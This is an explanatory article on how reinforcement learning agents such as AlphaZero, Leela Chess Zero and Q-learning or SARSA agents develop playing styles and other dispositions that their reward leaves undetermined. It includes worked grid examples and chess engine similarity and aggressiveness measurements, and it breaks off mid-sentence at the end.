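# Playing styles and other dispositions that reward does not determine in reinforcement learning agents

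## How game-playing programs learn, and what they are rewarded for

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. A program acts, the training process scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and the process then adjusts the program to earn more reward in similar situations. Designers usually attach the reward to results, such as a won game, and most results can be reached in many ways. Trained programs, often called agents, still develop habits of the kind chess players call style. Where several actions would earn the same reward, one agent may keep picking the same kind of action while another agent of equal strength keeps picking a different kind.

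The standard example is AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess and the result of each practice game, but no human games to study and no advice about good play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, reported a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. They also quoted the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who had gone through thousands of AlphaZero's games with his co-author Natasha Regan. Sadler described its play much as one describes a person's, pointing to "the way its pieces swarm around the opponent's king with purpose and power", and he found the same style across a very wide range of positions and openings.

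Those remarks come from DeepMind's own publicity, and Sadler and Regan had a book about AlphaZero due out the next month. Even so, the description is quite specific, and DeepMind rewarded nothing resembling it. AlphaZero learned from results alone, yet it developed a recognisable style of play. Knowing what the training adjusts, and in response to what, helps explain how that could happen.

### Reward, policy and value estimate

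Reinforcement learning usually aims to maximise the expected sum of all future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) describes how this applies to AlphaZero's chess. The reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. It is 0 at every move before the end, and γ is 1, so delay does not reduce the reward. The sum therefore equals a single number, the result of the game, which the literature calls z.

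An agent's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Its value estimate is its prediction of the reward it will eventually get from a given situation. In chess, that prediction equals the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. A value of 0 can therefore mean a certain draw or a position that each side wins half the time.

AlphaZero uses a single neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. The network takes a position s and returns both a list of move probabilities p and a value estimate v, written (p, v) = f_θ(s). The input includes the current position, the seven before it, castling rights, and a few counters. Before training, the parameters are random, and the program plays randomly.

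### The search

AlphaZero doesn't simply play the move with the highest probability in p. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which samples lines of play and averages their estimated values. Each sample, called a simulation, starts from the position on the board and follows moves through the tree of positions already examined. At each position s it takes the move a with the highest score on this formula:

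Q(s,a) + C(s) · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value of earlier simulations that went through the move. P(s,a) is the prior, the probability the policy network gives the move before any search. N(s) counts the simulations that passed through the position, and N(s,a) counts those that took the move. C(s) sets the weight on exploration and grows slowly as the search goes on. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the search adds the value to the totals of all the moves that led there.

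The first term of the formula, Q, favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second term favours moves with a high prior, but it shrinks each time the search tries the move, so the search also tries moves it has neglected.

When two moves have the same estimated value, the search divides its visits between them roughly in proportion to their priors. Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position, C is 1, and two moves both have a Q of 0.20. One has a prior of 0.6 and 60 visits, which gives it a bonus of 0.6 × 10 / 61, or about 0.098. The other has a prior of 0.1 and 9 visits, which gives it a bonus of 0.1 × 10 / 10, or 0.100, so the next simulation goes to it. Its bonus then drops below the first move's, and the search returns to the first move. If the Q values stay equal, the ratio of visits stays near six to one, which is the ratio of the priors.

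### One round of training

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for each move during training. It then picks its move at random from the probabilities π, which are each move's share of the visits in those simulations, so a move with 70% of the visits has a 70% chance of being played. In matches, it plays the most visited move. Training also adds random noise to the priors at the start of each search so that the practice games vary.

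AlphaZero plays both sides of these games, which is why the method is called self-play. When a game ends, the training process goes back over positions from it and changes the parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z - v)² - πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

- (z - v)² is the squared gap between the game's result z and the value estimate v. If the network put a position at 0.4 and the player to move went on to win, this term is 0.36; if the game was drawn, it is 0.16. Over many games the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average result, so v moves towards the expected outcome.
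- -πᵀ log p takes each move's share of the search visits, multiplies it by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, adds up the products and reverses the sign. It is smallest when p equals π. The network thus learns to produce at once the probabilities that previously took 800 simulations.
- c‖θ‖² is the regularisation term: a constant c times the sum of the squares of all the parameters. It holds the parameters down in size and has nothing to do with chess.

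The updated network plays the next games. Its better priors and values improve the search, and the improved search provides better training targets. For chess, this cycle ran for 700,000 updates and 44 million games, which took about nine hours. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the final version of the work, reports that independent training runs all reached similar strength. The same procedure also worked for shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separate network for each game. A network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

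The reward appears only in the first term of the loss, so it affects the policy indirectly. The policy is trained to match the search, which relies on value estimates fitted to game results. If the search visits two moves of equal value in proportion to their priors, π is already about the same as p for those moves, and the second term barely changes the policy's preference between them. A preference that doesn't lose games can therefore persist, apart from any effect of the added noise.

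AlphaZero started with little knowledge beyond the rules. Silver and colleagues list the exceptions in the 2017 paper: the network's layout matches the grid of the board, the typical number of legal moves sets the scale of the exploration noise, and training stops very long games and scores them as draws. None of these is a hint about how to play well. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, stress that the program never saw human data, which rules out the simplest explanation of its style, that it learned it from people.

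### Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so much of what outsiders know about such programs comes from an open reproduction, Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0). According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page, Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, started the project in 2018. Volunteers run self-play games on their own computers and upload them to a central server, which uses them to train new networks and sends the networks back to the volunteers. Like AlphaZero, Leela began from random play and combines a policy and a value estimate with the same kind of search.

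Leela Chess Zero has since diverged from AlphaZero. In 2022 its developers moved to transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The project's *Alphazero Primer* lists two differences in the network's output: separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and an estimate of how many moves remain. The project has also trained more than one network, so any claim about "Leela's style" is about a particular network. Haque and colleagues (2021) describe one family of networks trained by self-play and a second, stronger family that was trained on the first family's game records and used in tournaments.

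### Stockfish

Stockfish instead uses alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and discards lines that cannot affect the choice. It also skips many moves merely because they look unpromising (over 90%, according to the Stockfish FAQ). Silver and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that MCTS averages over many positions, so errors in the evaluation tend to cancel, while alpha-beta search relies on a single best line and can carry the largest error to the root of the search tree. Two programs with identical evaluations could therefore still choose different moves.

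For most of its history, Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula written by people. The formula added up points for material (the pieces on the board), mobility, pawn structure, king safety and many other features, using tuned weights. In August 2020, the developers added a small neural network that took over evaluation within the same alpha-beta search, and Stockfish gained roughly 90 rating points in their tests. They removed the formula altogether in version 16.1, released in 2024.

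According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, developers decide whether to accept a change by having the changed version play the existing one many thousands of times, until the result is statistically clear. An ordinary change must make the program stronger. A simplification, which makes the code shorter or clearer, only has to avoid making it noticeably weaker. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* page gives the margins for long games as 0.5 to 2.5 rating points for gains and -1.75 to 0.25 for simplifications. One simplification in the Stockfish guide, which removed a pawn count from the evaluation, passed after about 129,000 games. Game results therefore determine which changes Stockfish keeps, too, although people propose them. A change that affects only the manner of play would normally fail unless it also made the code simpler.

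The current version is Stockfish 19, which NextChessMove's *Dev Builds* (2026) dates to September 5, 2026. According to its announcement, the Stockfish team trained the new network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. The previous release already used networks trained on over 100 billion positions of Leela's evaluation data. Stockfish is still not a reinforcement learning agent in AlphaZero's sense, since its network learns to match given scores, but its evaluations now derive partly from Leela's self-play. The contrast between handcrafted and learned chess, which made sense in 2018, therefore no longer describes the two programs.

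### Elo, centipawns and WDL

Elo is a rating scale for playing strength. A player who is d points ahead has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400)), or about 64% for a lead of 100 points. AlphaZero's result in its 1,000-game match corresponds to a lead of only about 52 points, because so many games were draws, which count as half a win.

A centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn, the traditional unit of a chess program's evaluation. Stockfish now scales its numbers so that an advantage of 1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent. WDL stands for the estimated probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss from a position. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that AlphaZero and early versions of Leela combined these probabilities into one number by counting a draw as half a win.

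### What the reward leaves out

AlphaZero gets no reward for material. Stockfish's old formula gave points for each piece directly, whereas in AlphaZero's training a queen matters only so far as having one tends to win games. Its value is instrumental, meaning that it comes entirely from helping to obtain reward. The same is true of piece activity, which is how many useful squares the pieces can reach, and of mobility, the part of activity that can be counted. AlphaZero is known for keeping its pieces active, although DeepMind never rewarded it for doing so.

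The length of the game doesn't affect the reward either. With a discount factor of 0.99 per move, a win after 30 moves would be worth 0.74 and a win after 100 moves 0.37. With a factor of 1, both are worth 1. The program still has some incentive to make progress, because the rules allow a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move and because training scores overlong games as draws, but this falls well short of a reward for speed. Leela's developers evidently found the lack of one a nuisance. *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced the moves-left estimate for Leela Chess Zero, which the developers hoped would make the search take shorter routes to a win and do less "shuffling", that is, moving pieces without getting anywhere.

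Nor is there any bonus for margin. Checkmate with three extra pieces and checkmate with the bare minimum both bring +1.

When two moves have equal value, the reward gives no reason to choose one over the other. Players have long believed that chess is a draw with best play on both sides. If they are right, every first move that keeps the draw has a value of exactly 0 against a perfect opponent. AlphaZero breaks exact ties at random, but exact ties between computed numbers are rare, and the priors have steered most of the search's visits toward one move long before a tie could arise. Zahavy and colleagues argue more broadly that chess is too large for any such agent to solve. Training arrives at one particular solution, possibly a nearly optimal one, which depends on the limits of the agent's memory and computing power and on the games it happened to learn from.

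## When a reward leaves the choice open

Chess is too large for anyone to list its tied moves, but ties also occur in problems small enough to solve by hand. For example, an agent on a three-by-three grid might start in the bottom left cell and have to reach the top right one. It can move right, up, left or down, and a move into the edge leaves it where it is. Every move brings a reward of -1. The shortest routes take four moves, two right and two up, which can be ordered in six ways. With R for right and U for up, these are RRUU, RURU, RUUR, URRU, URUR and UURR. All six routes earn a total of -4, and every other route earns less.

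Suppose a trained agent takes RRUU every time. An observer could predict that it will go right first, but the reward does not require this habit, because an agent that always went up first would receive the same reward.

### The set of optimal policies

The optimal value of a situation, or state, written V\*(s), is the highest expected reward that any policy can obtain from there. On the grid, it is minus the number of steps to the goal. The optimal action value, Q\*(s,a), is the expected reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In the starting corner, Q\* is -4 for right and up, and -5 for left and down, which waste a move by bumping the agent into the edge.

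A policy is optimal if it obtains V\* from every state. All optimal policies therefore share one value function, and they can differ only where two or more actions have the highest Q\*. Tavakoli, Ghiassian and Rakićević (2024), in *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients*, point out that breaking these ties in every possible way, including at random with any probabilities, generates the whole set of optimal policies. *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (2026) similarly defines a deterministic optimal policy as a choice of one of the best actions for each state.

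On the grid, four cells have two best actions each: the start, the cell to its right, the cell above it and the centre. The other four non-goal cells have one. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 optimal deterministic policies for six routes, because a policy also fixes what the agent would do in cells it never enters.

A policy that is optimal from one starting point need not be optimal from every other, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that such a policy need not act well in states it never visits. If only the reward earned from the bottom left corner counts, the agent may do anything in the four cells off its route. With four moves available in each, that gives 4⁴ = 256 policies per route and 1,536 in all. The reward therefore leaves open both which of the equally good routes the agent takes and what it would do in situations that never come up.

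Leike (2016) writes in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, that how an agent breaks a tie "is irrelevant and can be arbitrary". This is true as far as reward goes, but how the agent breaks a tie may still matter a good deal to someone who has to play against it or work with it.

### Something has to break the tie

*Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) includes a short proof that a deterministic agent must favour one of two tied actions. Swapping the actions' names leaves the tie unchanged, so a deterministic rule picks the same name both times. Going right at the start of the grid is weak evidence of a disposition, because every deterministic optimal agent goes either right or up there. Making the same choice in all four tied cells is better evidence, because only two of the 16 optimal policies do so.

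An agent that chooses at random can also mislead an observer. If it tosses a fair coin at each tie, it takes RRUU a quarter of the time, although RRUU is only one of six routes, because after two moves to the right only upward moves remain. Before claiming that an agent prefers certain routes, an observer has to work out how often an agent without preferences would take them.

Trivial details can break the tie. Many programs return the first of several equal entries in a list, so an agent may go right because a programmer typed "right" before "up". Theorists sometimes specify a tie-breaking rule explicitly. For example, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) numbers the possible distributions of outcomes and, in a tie, picks the lowest-numbered one.

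Sampling can also settle a choice that the reward leaves open. When an agent has too many actions to check, it may draw a limited number of candidates and take the best of them. *Poisson Tangent Limits and Critical Policy Switching for Sampled Bellman Operators* (2026) proves that, at an exact tie between isolated best actions, the agent's choice converges to a random one with definite probabilities. These depend on future costs and on how much room there is around each best action for candidates that are nearly as good, so equally good actions can have unequal chances of being chosen.

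### Named, favoured or left open

A reward can relate to a behaviour in three ways. It names the behaviour if the agent receives reward for the behaviour itself, regardless of the outcome. It favours the behaviour as a means if the agent receives no reward for it directly, but the best policy with the behaviour gets more reward than the best policy without it. It leaves the behaviour open if the two policies get the same reward. With small changes to the grid, going right first becomes an example of each.

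| Relation | Change to the grid | Best return, right first | Best return, up first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | A bonus of 0.5 if the first move is to the right | -3.5 | -4 |
| Favoured as a means | Mud in the cell above the start, which costs an extra 1 to enter | -4 | -5 |
| Left open | None | -4 | -4 |

In the muddy grid, the reward has no term for direction. The agent goes right because going up earns less reward, and if someone moved the mud to the cell on the right, a retrained agent would go up. In the unchanged grid, both directions earn the same reward, so the habit has to be explained by the program, the random numbers or the course of training.

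An observer who sees only the agent's route can't tell these cases apart. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour, and stress that two different rewards may result in exactly the same optimal policy. Outsiders know AlphaZero's reward, and it has no term for active pieces. It is harder to tell whether the reward still favours active pieces or leaves the choice open, because that depends on how much they help to win games.

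### Near ties and mistaken ties

A tiny change in reward can break an exact tie. If the reward for entering one cell of the grid were 0.001 lower than for the others, every route through it would stop being optimal, though hardly anyone would care about the difference. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) gives an example in which the set of optimal policies changes abruptly at a single value of one unknown number. It also considers stricter standards of optimality, which distinguish between policies that tie under a looser one. Ties under the looser standard can make it impossible to learn which policy is best under the stricter one.

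For real agents, the near tie is a more useful notion. Leike calls a policy ε-optimal if its value is less than ε below the optimum after every possible history. ε has to be chosen by judgement and stated in some unit. In chess, where values run from -1 to 1, a loss of 0.01 over a whole game is half a percentage point of expected score, or about 3.5 Elo points between equal players. Stockfish's developers test for gains smaller than that. A player who gives up 0.01 on each of 40 moves loses 0.40 in total, which is too much to count as a near tie.

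The size of the loss also depends on the agent's situation when someone measures it. An optimal policy takes optimal actions in every situation it can reach, but Leike points out that a policy that is ε-optimal at the start may not be ε-optimal later. Suppose a chess program reaches a certain kind of ending in one game in a hundred, and always draws it when it could have forced a win. This mistake lowers the program's value by 1 in that ending but by only 0.01 at the first move.

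Other ties exist only in the agent's estimates. A network may give two moves the same value even though one of them leads to a forced loss twenty moves later. An agent can also estimate different values for two actions whose true values are equal. On the grid, a half-trained agent might value right at -4.02 and up at -3.98, and then always go up. Because it acts on its estimates, it chooses up just as it would choose an action that really was better.

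Errors of this kind can be systematic. Q-learning, a standard method that learns an estimate of Q\* for every action, can develop what looks like a taste for gambling but is an error in its estimates. In a well-known demonstration, the agent can go right and finish with 0, or go left and then pick one of many actions whose rewards vary widely around an average of -0.1. Going right is better on average, so the reward does not leave the choice open. But Q-learning values going left by the highest of many noisy estimates, which is usually too high. As a result, the agent goes left far more often than right early in training, and still goes left somewhat too often after hundreds of attempts.

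### Drawn moves against fallible opponents

In chess, a move that gives away a pawn for nothing gets the same result against a perfect opponent as the best move, if both keep the draw. No strong player, human or machine, treats the two moves as equal, because opponents make mistakes.

Suppose one move leads to a drawn ending, while another keeps the position complicated. In the complicated position, the opponent makes a mistake and loses 10% of the time, the player does so 4% of the time, and the other games are drawn. The first move has an expected reward of 0, and the second 0.10 - 0.04 = 0.06. Both moves keep the draw against perfect play, but the second has the higher expected reward against this opponent.

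Whether two chess moves earn the same expected reward therefore depends on the opponent. AlphaZero trained against copies of itself, so its value estimates reflect the mistakes those copies made, and moves that did equally well against them may not do equally well against Stockfish or a human. The same applies to won positions, where many moves win against any competent opponent.

Against any opponent, reward still leaves open the choice between a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing, because the two have the same expected value. A player who avoids risk and one who enjoys it can choose differently for a whole career and end up with the same score.

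### The cliff

A classic exercise called cliff walking is also usually interpreted in terms of risk. The agent crosses a grid of four rows and twelve columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten cells between those corners are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of -1, and stepping off the cliff gives -100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves, while a route along the top row takes 17.

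Agents trained with Q-learning learn to walk along the edge, while those trained with SARSA, another standard method, learn a longer route through the upper part of the grid. The reward is the same for both, so this looks like a difference in temperament between a bold agent and a cautious one.

The two methods differ in one term. After each move, both compare their old estimate for the move with a target and adjust the estimate towards it:

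- Q-learning's target is r + γ max Q(s′,a), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.
- SARSA's target is r + γ Q(s′,a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next.

While learning, both agents explore by making a random move one time in ten. A quarter of the random moves go down, so each move along the edge has a 2.5% chance of a fall, and the chance of at least one fall in ten moves is about 22%. At 100 points a fall, the expected loss is far greater than the loss from the four extra moves of the top route. SARSA's estimates account for the random moves because they are based on what the agent actually does, while Q-learning estimates values as if the agent will act perfectly from the next move on. Q-learning therefore finds the better route for an agent that makes no random moves, but it earns less than SARSA as long as the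 random moves continue.

Tavakoli and colleagues state that, in general, SARSA reaches the optimal values only if it stops exploring in the limit, whereas Q-learning can reach them without meeting this condition. If the designers gradually reduce exploration to zero, both agents end up on the edge.

*CAMEO* (Alami Chehboune, Llorente and colleagues, 2022) presents the two routes as policies that are both optimal but carry different risks. Under the task's own reward this is wrong. For an agent that never slips, a return of -13 is better than -17, and only one route takes 13 moves, so only that route is optimal. The paper's experiment gives good support to a weaker claim, that policies can solve the task by different routes without all being optimal. In a sample of 100 policies that all solved the task, the shortest routes were used most, but the others were also used fairly often.

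An agent that does slip gets more reward by being cautious, and SARSA learns caution for that reason. The reward leaves open only whether the agent should plan for its own slips, and the designers decide that, perhaps without noticing, when they choose the method.

### Odd gaits and style rewards

Walking is a messier case, with a longer history. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), Heess, TB and colleagues trained simulated bodies at DeepMind to cross terrain with hurdles, gaps and walls. The reward was mainly for forward speed, with a small penalty for effort and, depending on the body, terms for posture, keeping to the middle of the track and not falling over. No term rewarded jumping itself, but the agents learned to jump over hurdles. The reward favoured jumping as a means, since an agent that stops at a hurdle earns nothing for speed.

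The reward constrained the arms much less. The humanoid body, with 21 powered degrees of freedom, developed what Heess and colleagues call "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits", and the gaits differed considerably between runs with the same settings and different seeds. Some of these differences went with differences in learning speed or final performance, so those runs had probably got stuck on a worse solution. Others did not, which suggests that those gaits were about equally good, and only these cases are near ties. The simpler bodies varied much less from seed to seed, perhaps because they have fewer ways to move forward.

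People wanted characters that moved naturally, and the remedy was to put that into the reward. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, split the reward into a task part, which covers what the character should do, and a style part, which covers how:

r = w_G · r_G + w_S · r_S

The task reward and the style reward each have a weight of 0.5. The style reward comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish recorded motion from the character's own. Training pushes its output D towards 1 for recorded motion and -1 for the character's, and the style reward is 1 - 0.25(D - 1)², with a floor of 0. A movement therefore earns 1 if it is classified as recorded (D = 1), 0.75 if the output is midway (D = 0), and 0 if it is classified as the character's (D = -1). Depending on the recordings used, the same character learns to walk stealthily or like a zombie.

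Characters trained on the task reward alone did about as well at the tasks as those also trained with a style reward, but they looked much less lifelike, so the task reward had left natural movement more or less open. Adding a style reward makes style part of what is rewarded, so it is no longer an open choice.

However, a style could also limit the character's score, depending on the speed the task required. In one task the character had to move in a given direction at a target speed between 1 and 5 metres per second. When trained with recordings of walking, jogging and running, it scored 0.90 out of 1. With recordings of walking only, it scored 0.46, because it never learned to run and couldn't reach the higher speeds. The zombie style scored 0.94, but Peng and colleagues had fixed its target speed at 1 metre per second, which is a much easier task.

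Style rewards have since spread from animation to robots. *FMP* (2026) belongs to a newer group of methods that replace the discriminator with a generative model trained beforehand. It similarly describes the motion data as determining what movement is likely, and the task reward as determining which motion to make and when. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) gives the style reward a weight of only 0.1, against 0.9 for the task, and draws on 127 clips of human walking. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a style reward helped a humanoid robot learn to walk faster and more accurately but restricted its movements in running and jumping, so the developers left it out for those.

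### Same behaviour, different insides

In machine learning, the existence of many equally good models is called the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) traces the term's use in the field to the statistician Leo Breiman in 2001. It defines two models as belonging to the same Rashomon set if their scores on every chosen performance measure differ by no more than a stated margin. This extends the idea of a near tie to whole models. The models in a set may behave differently in ways the measures don't capture, and which one a developer gets can depend on something as arbitrary as the seed.

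Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, use the term more strictly, for policies that behave identically and differ only internally. They trained 100 networks with different seeds to imitate the same optimal policy for a simulated taxi, which has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They then compared the resulting policies exactly, using a model checker, a program that works through every situation a policy can reach. Of these networks, 82 behaved identically and always finished all five jobs.

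Gross and colleagues ranked the inputs to each of these 82 networks by how strongly they affected the network's output. Some networks relied more on the fuel level and others more on the taxi's position. These rankings are rough, and a different measure of importance might have grouped the networks differently.

Five policies that were identical on five jobs differed when they were given more. With six jobs, three always finished, one finished 87.5% of the time and one half the time. With seven, the success rates were 100%, 94%, 18%, 0% and 0%. These networks learned by imitation, without any reward, so the experiment doesn't show how often reinforcement learning produces such hidden differences. It does show that policies can differ in situations that training leaves open, and that watching the taxis complete five jobs would not have revealed which could manage seven.

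## Measuring a playing style: Leela and Stockfish compared

To count as a style, a tendency in a chess program's play must be consistent, distinguish the program from others, and be independent of its strength. A consistent tendency recurs in new games, from other openings and against other opponents. Bringing out pieces and protecting the king don't distinguish a program, because every strong program does both. If a program attacks more than its rivals only because it calculates better, the tendency depends on strength, and a rival that caught up in calculation would attack just as often. A program that wins three games in a row by attacking the king may have an attacking style, but it may also have been lucky with its openings or have found winning attacks that any program of its strength would have found.

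Strength is the hardest of these to rule out. When two programs choose different moves, they may have different preferences, or one of them may have chosen a worse move.

### How often two programs choose the same move

Between 2010 and 2012, Don Dailey, a programmer of the chess program Komodo, wrote a tester that gives a program 8,238 positions and records the move it chooses in each. Two programs' agreement is the percentage of positions in which they choose the same move. Deep searches make the test less informative because they tend to find the same good moves even when the programs evaluate positions differently. In 2019 Ed Schröder, who wrote the program Rebel, and Chris Whittington avoided this problem by limiting 135 programs to searching one move ahead, where the choice of move depends mainly on the evaluation.

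Programs with no known connection agreed in about 35 to 40% of positions. Two programs that picked at random among three sensible moves would agree a third of the time, so the figure probably reflects how few sensible moves a typical position offers. An agreement of 40% is therefore no sign of a shared style. Versions of the same program agreed much more often, but only if they were close in time:

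| Years of development apart | Stockfish versions | Komodo versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 64% | 68% |
| 3 | 59% | 62% |
| 5 | 50% | 58% |
| 6 | 47% | 57% |
| 9 | 39% | – |

The years are approximate because each numbered version is counted as about a year's work. Stockfish 10 and Stockfish 1 agreed about as often as two unrelated programs, so a claim about Stockfish's style needs to name the version, just as a claim about Leela's needs to name the network.

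Agreement also rose with strength. Shredder 13 was about 325 rating points stronger than Shredder 12, and its highest agreement with any Stockfish version was 65%, against 45% for Shredder 12. Strong programs may converge because good moves are scarcer than bad ones, but the results for Crafty, an older open-source program, suggest another explanation. Between versions 22.0 and 23.3, Crafty gained about 220 points and its agreement with a program called Strelka rose from 44% to 59%. It did not become similar to Stockfish, as it should have if strong programs generally converge on good moves. Independently developed programs also stayed at 35 to 40% agreement with all the others. This looks more like programmers adopting ideas or code from particular open programs, though a count of matching moves can't show which of these happened, or whether anyone copied anything.

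To check the results, Whittington and Schröder repeated the test in *Similarity Report 2019 Addendum*, using 160,000 positions from human and computer games, divided equally among four phases of the game. The same rises appeared in every phase. Komodo's early versions had gradually come to agree less with Stockfish, and then agreement jumped by about 15 percentage points with Komodo 9 and 10. Slow convergence on the best moves would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

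The test has a more basic limitation for the study of style. When two programs choose different moves, it doesn't measure how much better one move is than the other. The programs might differ on a thousand positions because they choose differently between nearly equal moves, or because one of them blunders a thousand times. A tester could distinguish these cases by evaluating both moves in each position with a deep search and keeping only the positions where the two values lie within a stated margin.

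The 2019 study covered only programs with alpha-beta search, so it left out Leela. In a separate run that August, Schröder, in *Similarity tester*, found "very low similarity" between Leela and Stockfish. Stockfish 10 was no closer to Leela than Stockfish 8 was. This counts against a suggestion by another forum member, Branko Radovanović, that conventional programs should play more like Leela as they improved, because Leela had no human preconceptions and so played close to the truth about chess. Whittington had already given a reason to doubt the idea: if chess is a draw, there are many ways to reach one.

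FireFather's *sim03* gives later results for newer programs, listing for each the program whose moves it matched most often. Leela 0.28 was closest to Fat Fritz, a different network running in Leela's search program, at 55.7%. Stockfish 15 was closest to Stockfish 14.1, at 64.3%. The list doesn't give a figure for Leela and Stockfish, but since no program matched Leela more often than Fat Fritz did, Leela's agreement with every Stockfish version in the test, from 8 to 15, was at most 55.7%.

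### Counting sacrifices

Move agreement can show that two programs differ, but not how they differ. Stefan Pohl, who tests chess programs in Berlin, wrote a tool that scores a single quality, aggressiveness, from the records of finished games. Pohl, in *EAS-Tool V6.0*, describes the 2025 version, in which a program earns points for:

- sacrifices in the games it wins, from a pawn up to a queen
- early sacrifices, meaning those made before half the average length of a win
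- short wins
- avoiding "bad draws", which are draws agreed before the endgame or after the program was at least a pawn ahead, unless it had also been at least a pawn behind.

Rebel Extreme 1.1 had the highest score on Pohl's list, about 749,000 points. Of these, 46% came from sacrifices, 15% from early sacrifices, 30% from short wins and 8% from avoiding bad draws.

In September 2025 Schröder tried the new version on games by 44 programs, against pools of opponents rated around 3400, 3500 and 3578. About 24% of Stockfish 17.1's wins contained a sacrifice. The figure was 1 to 3% for most conventional programs in the same tables, and about half for programs built to attack, such as Rebel Extreme 1.1 and Patricia.

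Stockfish's rate of sacrifices was also very steady, at 23.3%, 23.8% and 24.0% in the three pools, even though the strength of the opposition differed by nearly 180 points. This partly answers a doubt that Chesskobra (2024) raised on the same forum, in *Aggression Test*, about whether a program would get the same score against strong opponents as against weak ones.

The gap between Stockfish and the conventional programs is much less solid. Those programs seem to have been the opponents in Schröder's pools, so they won their games against a different set of programs from the one Stockfish faced. Pohl had posted a table of 16 strong programs in July 2024, and six of them appear in the same version in Schröder's strongest pool:

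| Program | Wins with a sacrifice, Pohl 2024 | Wins with a sacrifice, Schröder 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Titan 1.1 | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| Obsidian 13.0 | 11.8% | 2.3% |
| PlentyChess 2.1 | 11.3% | 2.4% |
| Alexandria 7.0 | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Berserk 13 | 9.7% | 1.9% |
| Seer 2.8 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Stockfish (16.1 in 2024, 17.1 in 2025) | 23.0% | 24.0% |

The six programs hadn't changed, so the opponents, the openings or the time limits must account for most of the difference. Stockfish sacrificed more often than the others in both tables, on average about twice as often in the first and more than ten times as often in the second. Quoting only the second table would greatly exaggerate how unusual Stockfish is.

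Other objections concern what the tool counts. It identifies sacrifices without evaluating positions, by looking for games in which the eventual winner had less material for eight plies (moves by one side) in a row. Schröder found a game that the tool had labelled a queen sacrifice although the player won the queen back after nine plies. Pohl replied that a longer interval would miss many real sacrifices. Schröder (2024), in *Question for Stefan about his EAS tool*, also questioned the rule for bad draws, because many endings with an extra pawn are draws anyway. When Pohl changed the threshold to two pawns, the number of bad draws fell by about half, but the ranking of the programs stayed nearly the same.

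Whittington's objection is more serious. A program that gives up a knight because it has calculated that it will win a rook six moves later isn't playing in an attacking style. It is counting material, and a faster program will see more such combinations. He expected the latest Stockfish to produce the most false sacrifices for this reason. He proposed a stricter test based on the line of play the program expects:

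1. The program's first move is not a capture.
2. The opponent's reply is a capture that leaves the program behind in material.
3. At the end of the line the program is still behind and has not recaptured the piece.
4. The program nevertheless evaluates the final position as better for itself, without having found a forced mate.

Under these rules, a sacrifice counts only if the program judges that something other than material makes up for the loss. Pohl's 2024 ranking gives the objection some support, since two versions of Stockfish came first and second. But strength can't fully explain the score, because Patricia, which its developer trained specifically to be aggressive, scores far higher than Stockfish despite being weaker. Hartmann (2025), in *Beyond Stockfish and Leela*, rated Patricia at 3041 in his own tests, against 3500 for Stockfish. The score apparently reflects a tendency to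 attack in Patricia, and some mixture of that tendency and calculating power in Stockfish.

Andreas Matthies, who wrote the program RubiChess, compared the tool to making racehorses run on two legs because humans do. Pohl accepted the comparison and replied that people watch the games, so aggressiveness has to be what people see as aggressive. That is reasonable for a measure of entertainment, but it is a weakness when explaining how a program chooses its moves, because a spectator may see daring in a move that the program evaluated as the safest.

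Schröder's tables and Pohl's 2024 ranking don't include Leela, so neither Stockfish's high score nor Leela's reputation for sacrifices establishes which engine is more aggressive.

### Comparing agents in similar situations

Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, attempts a definition that works for any game. In it, an agent has a preference function PF(b′, b), which scores a possible next situation b′ as seen from the current situation b. The agent picks the action a\* with the highest score:

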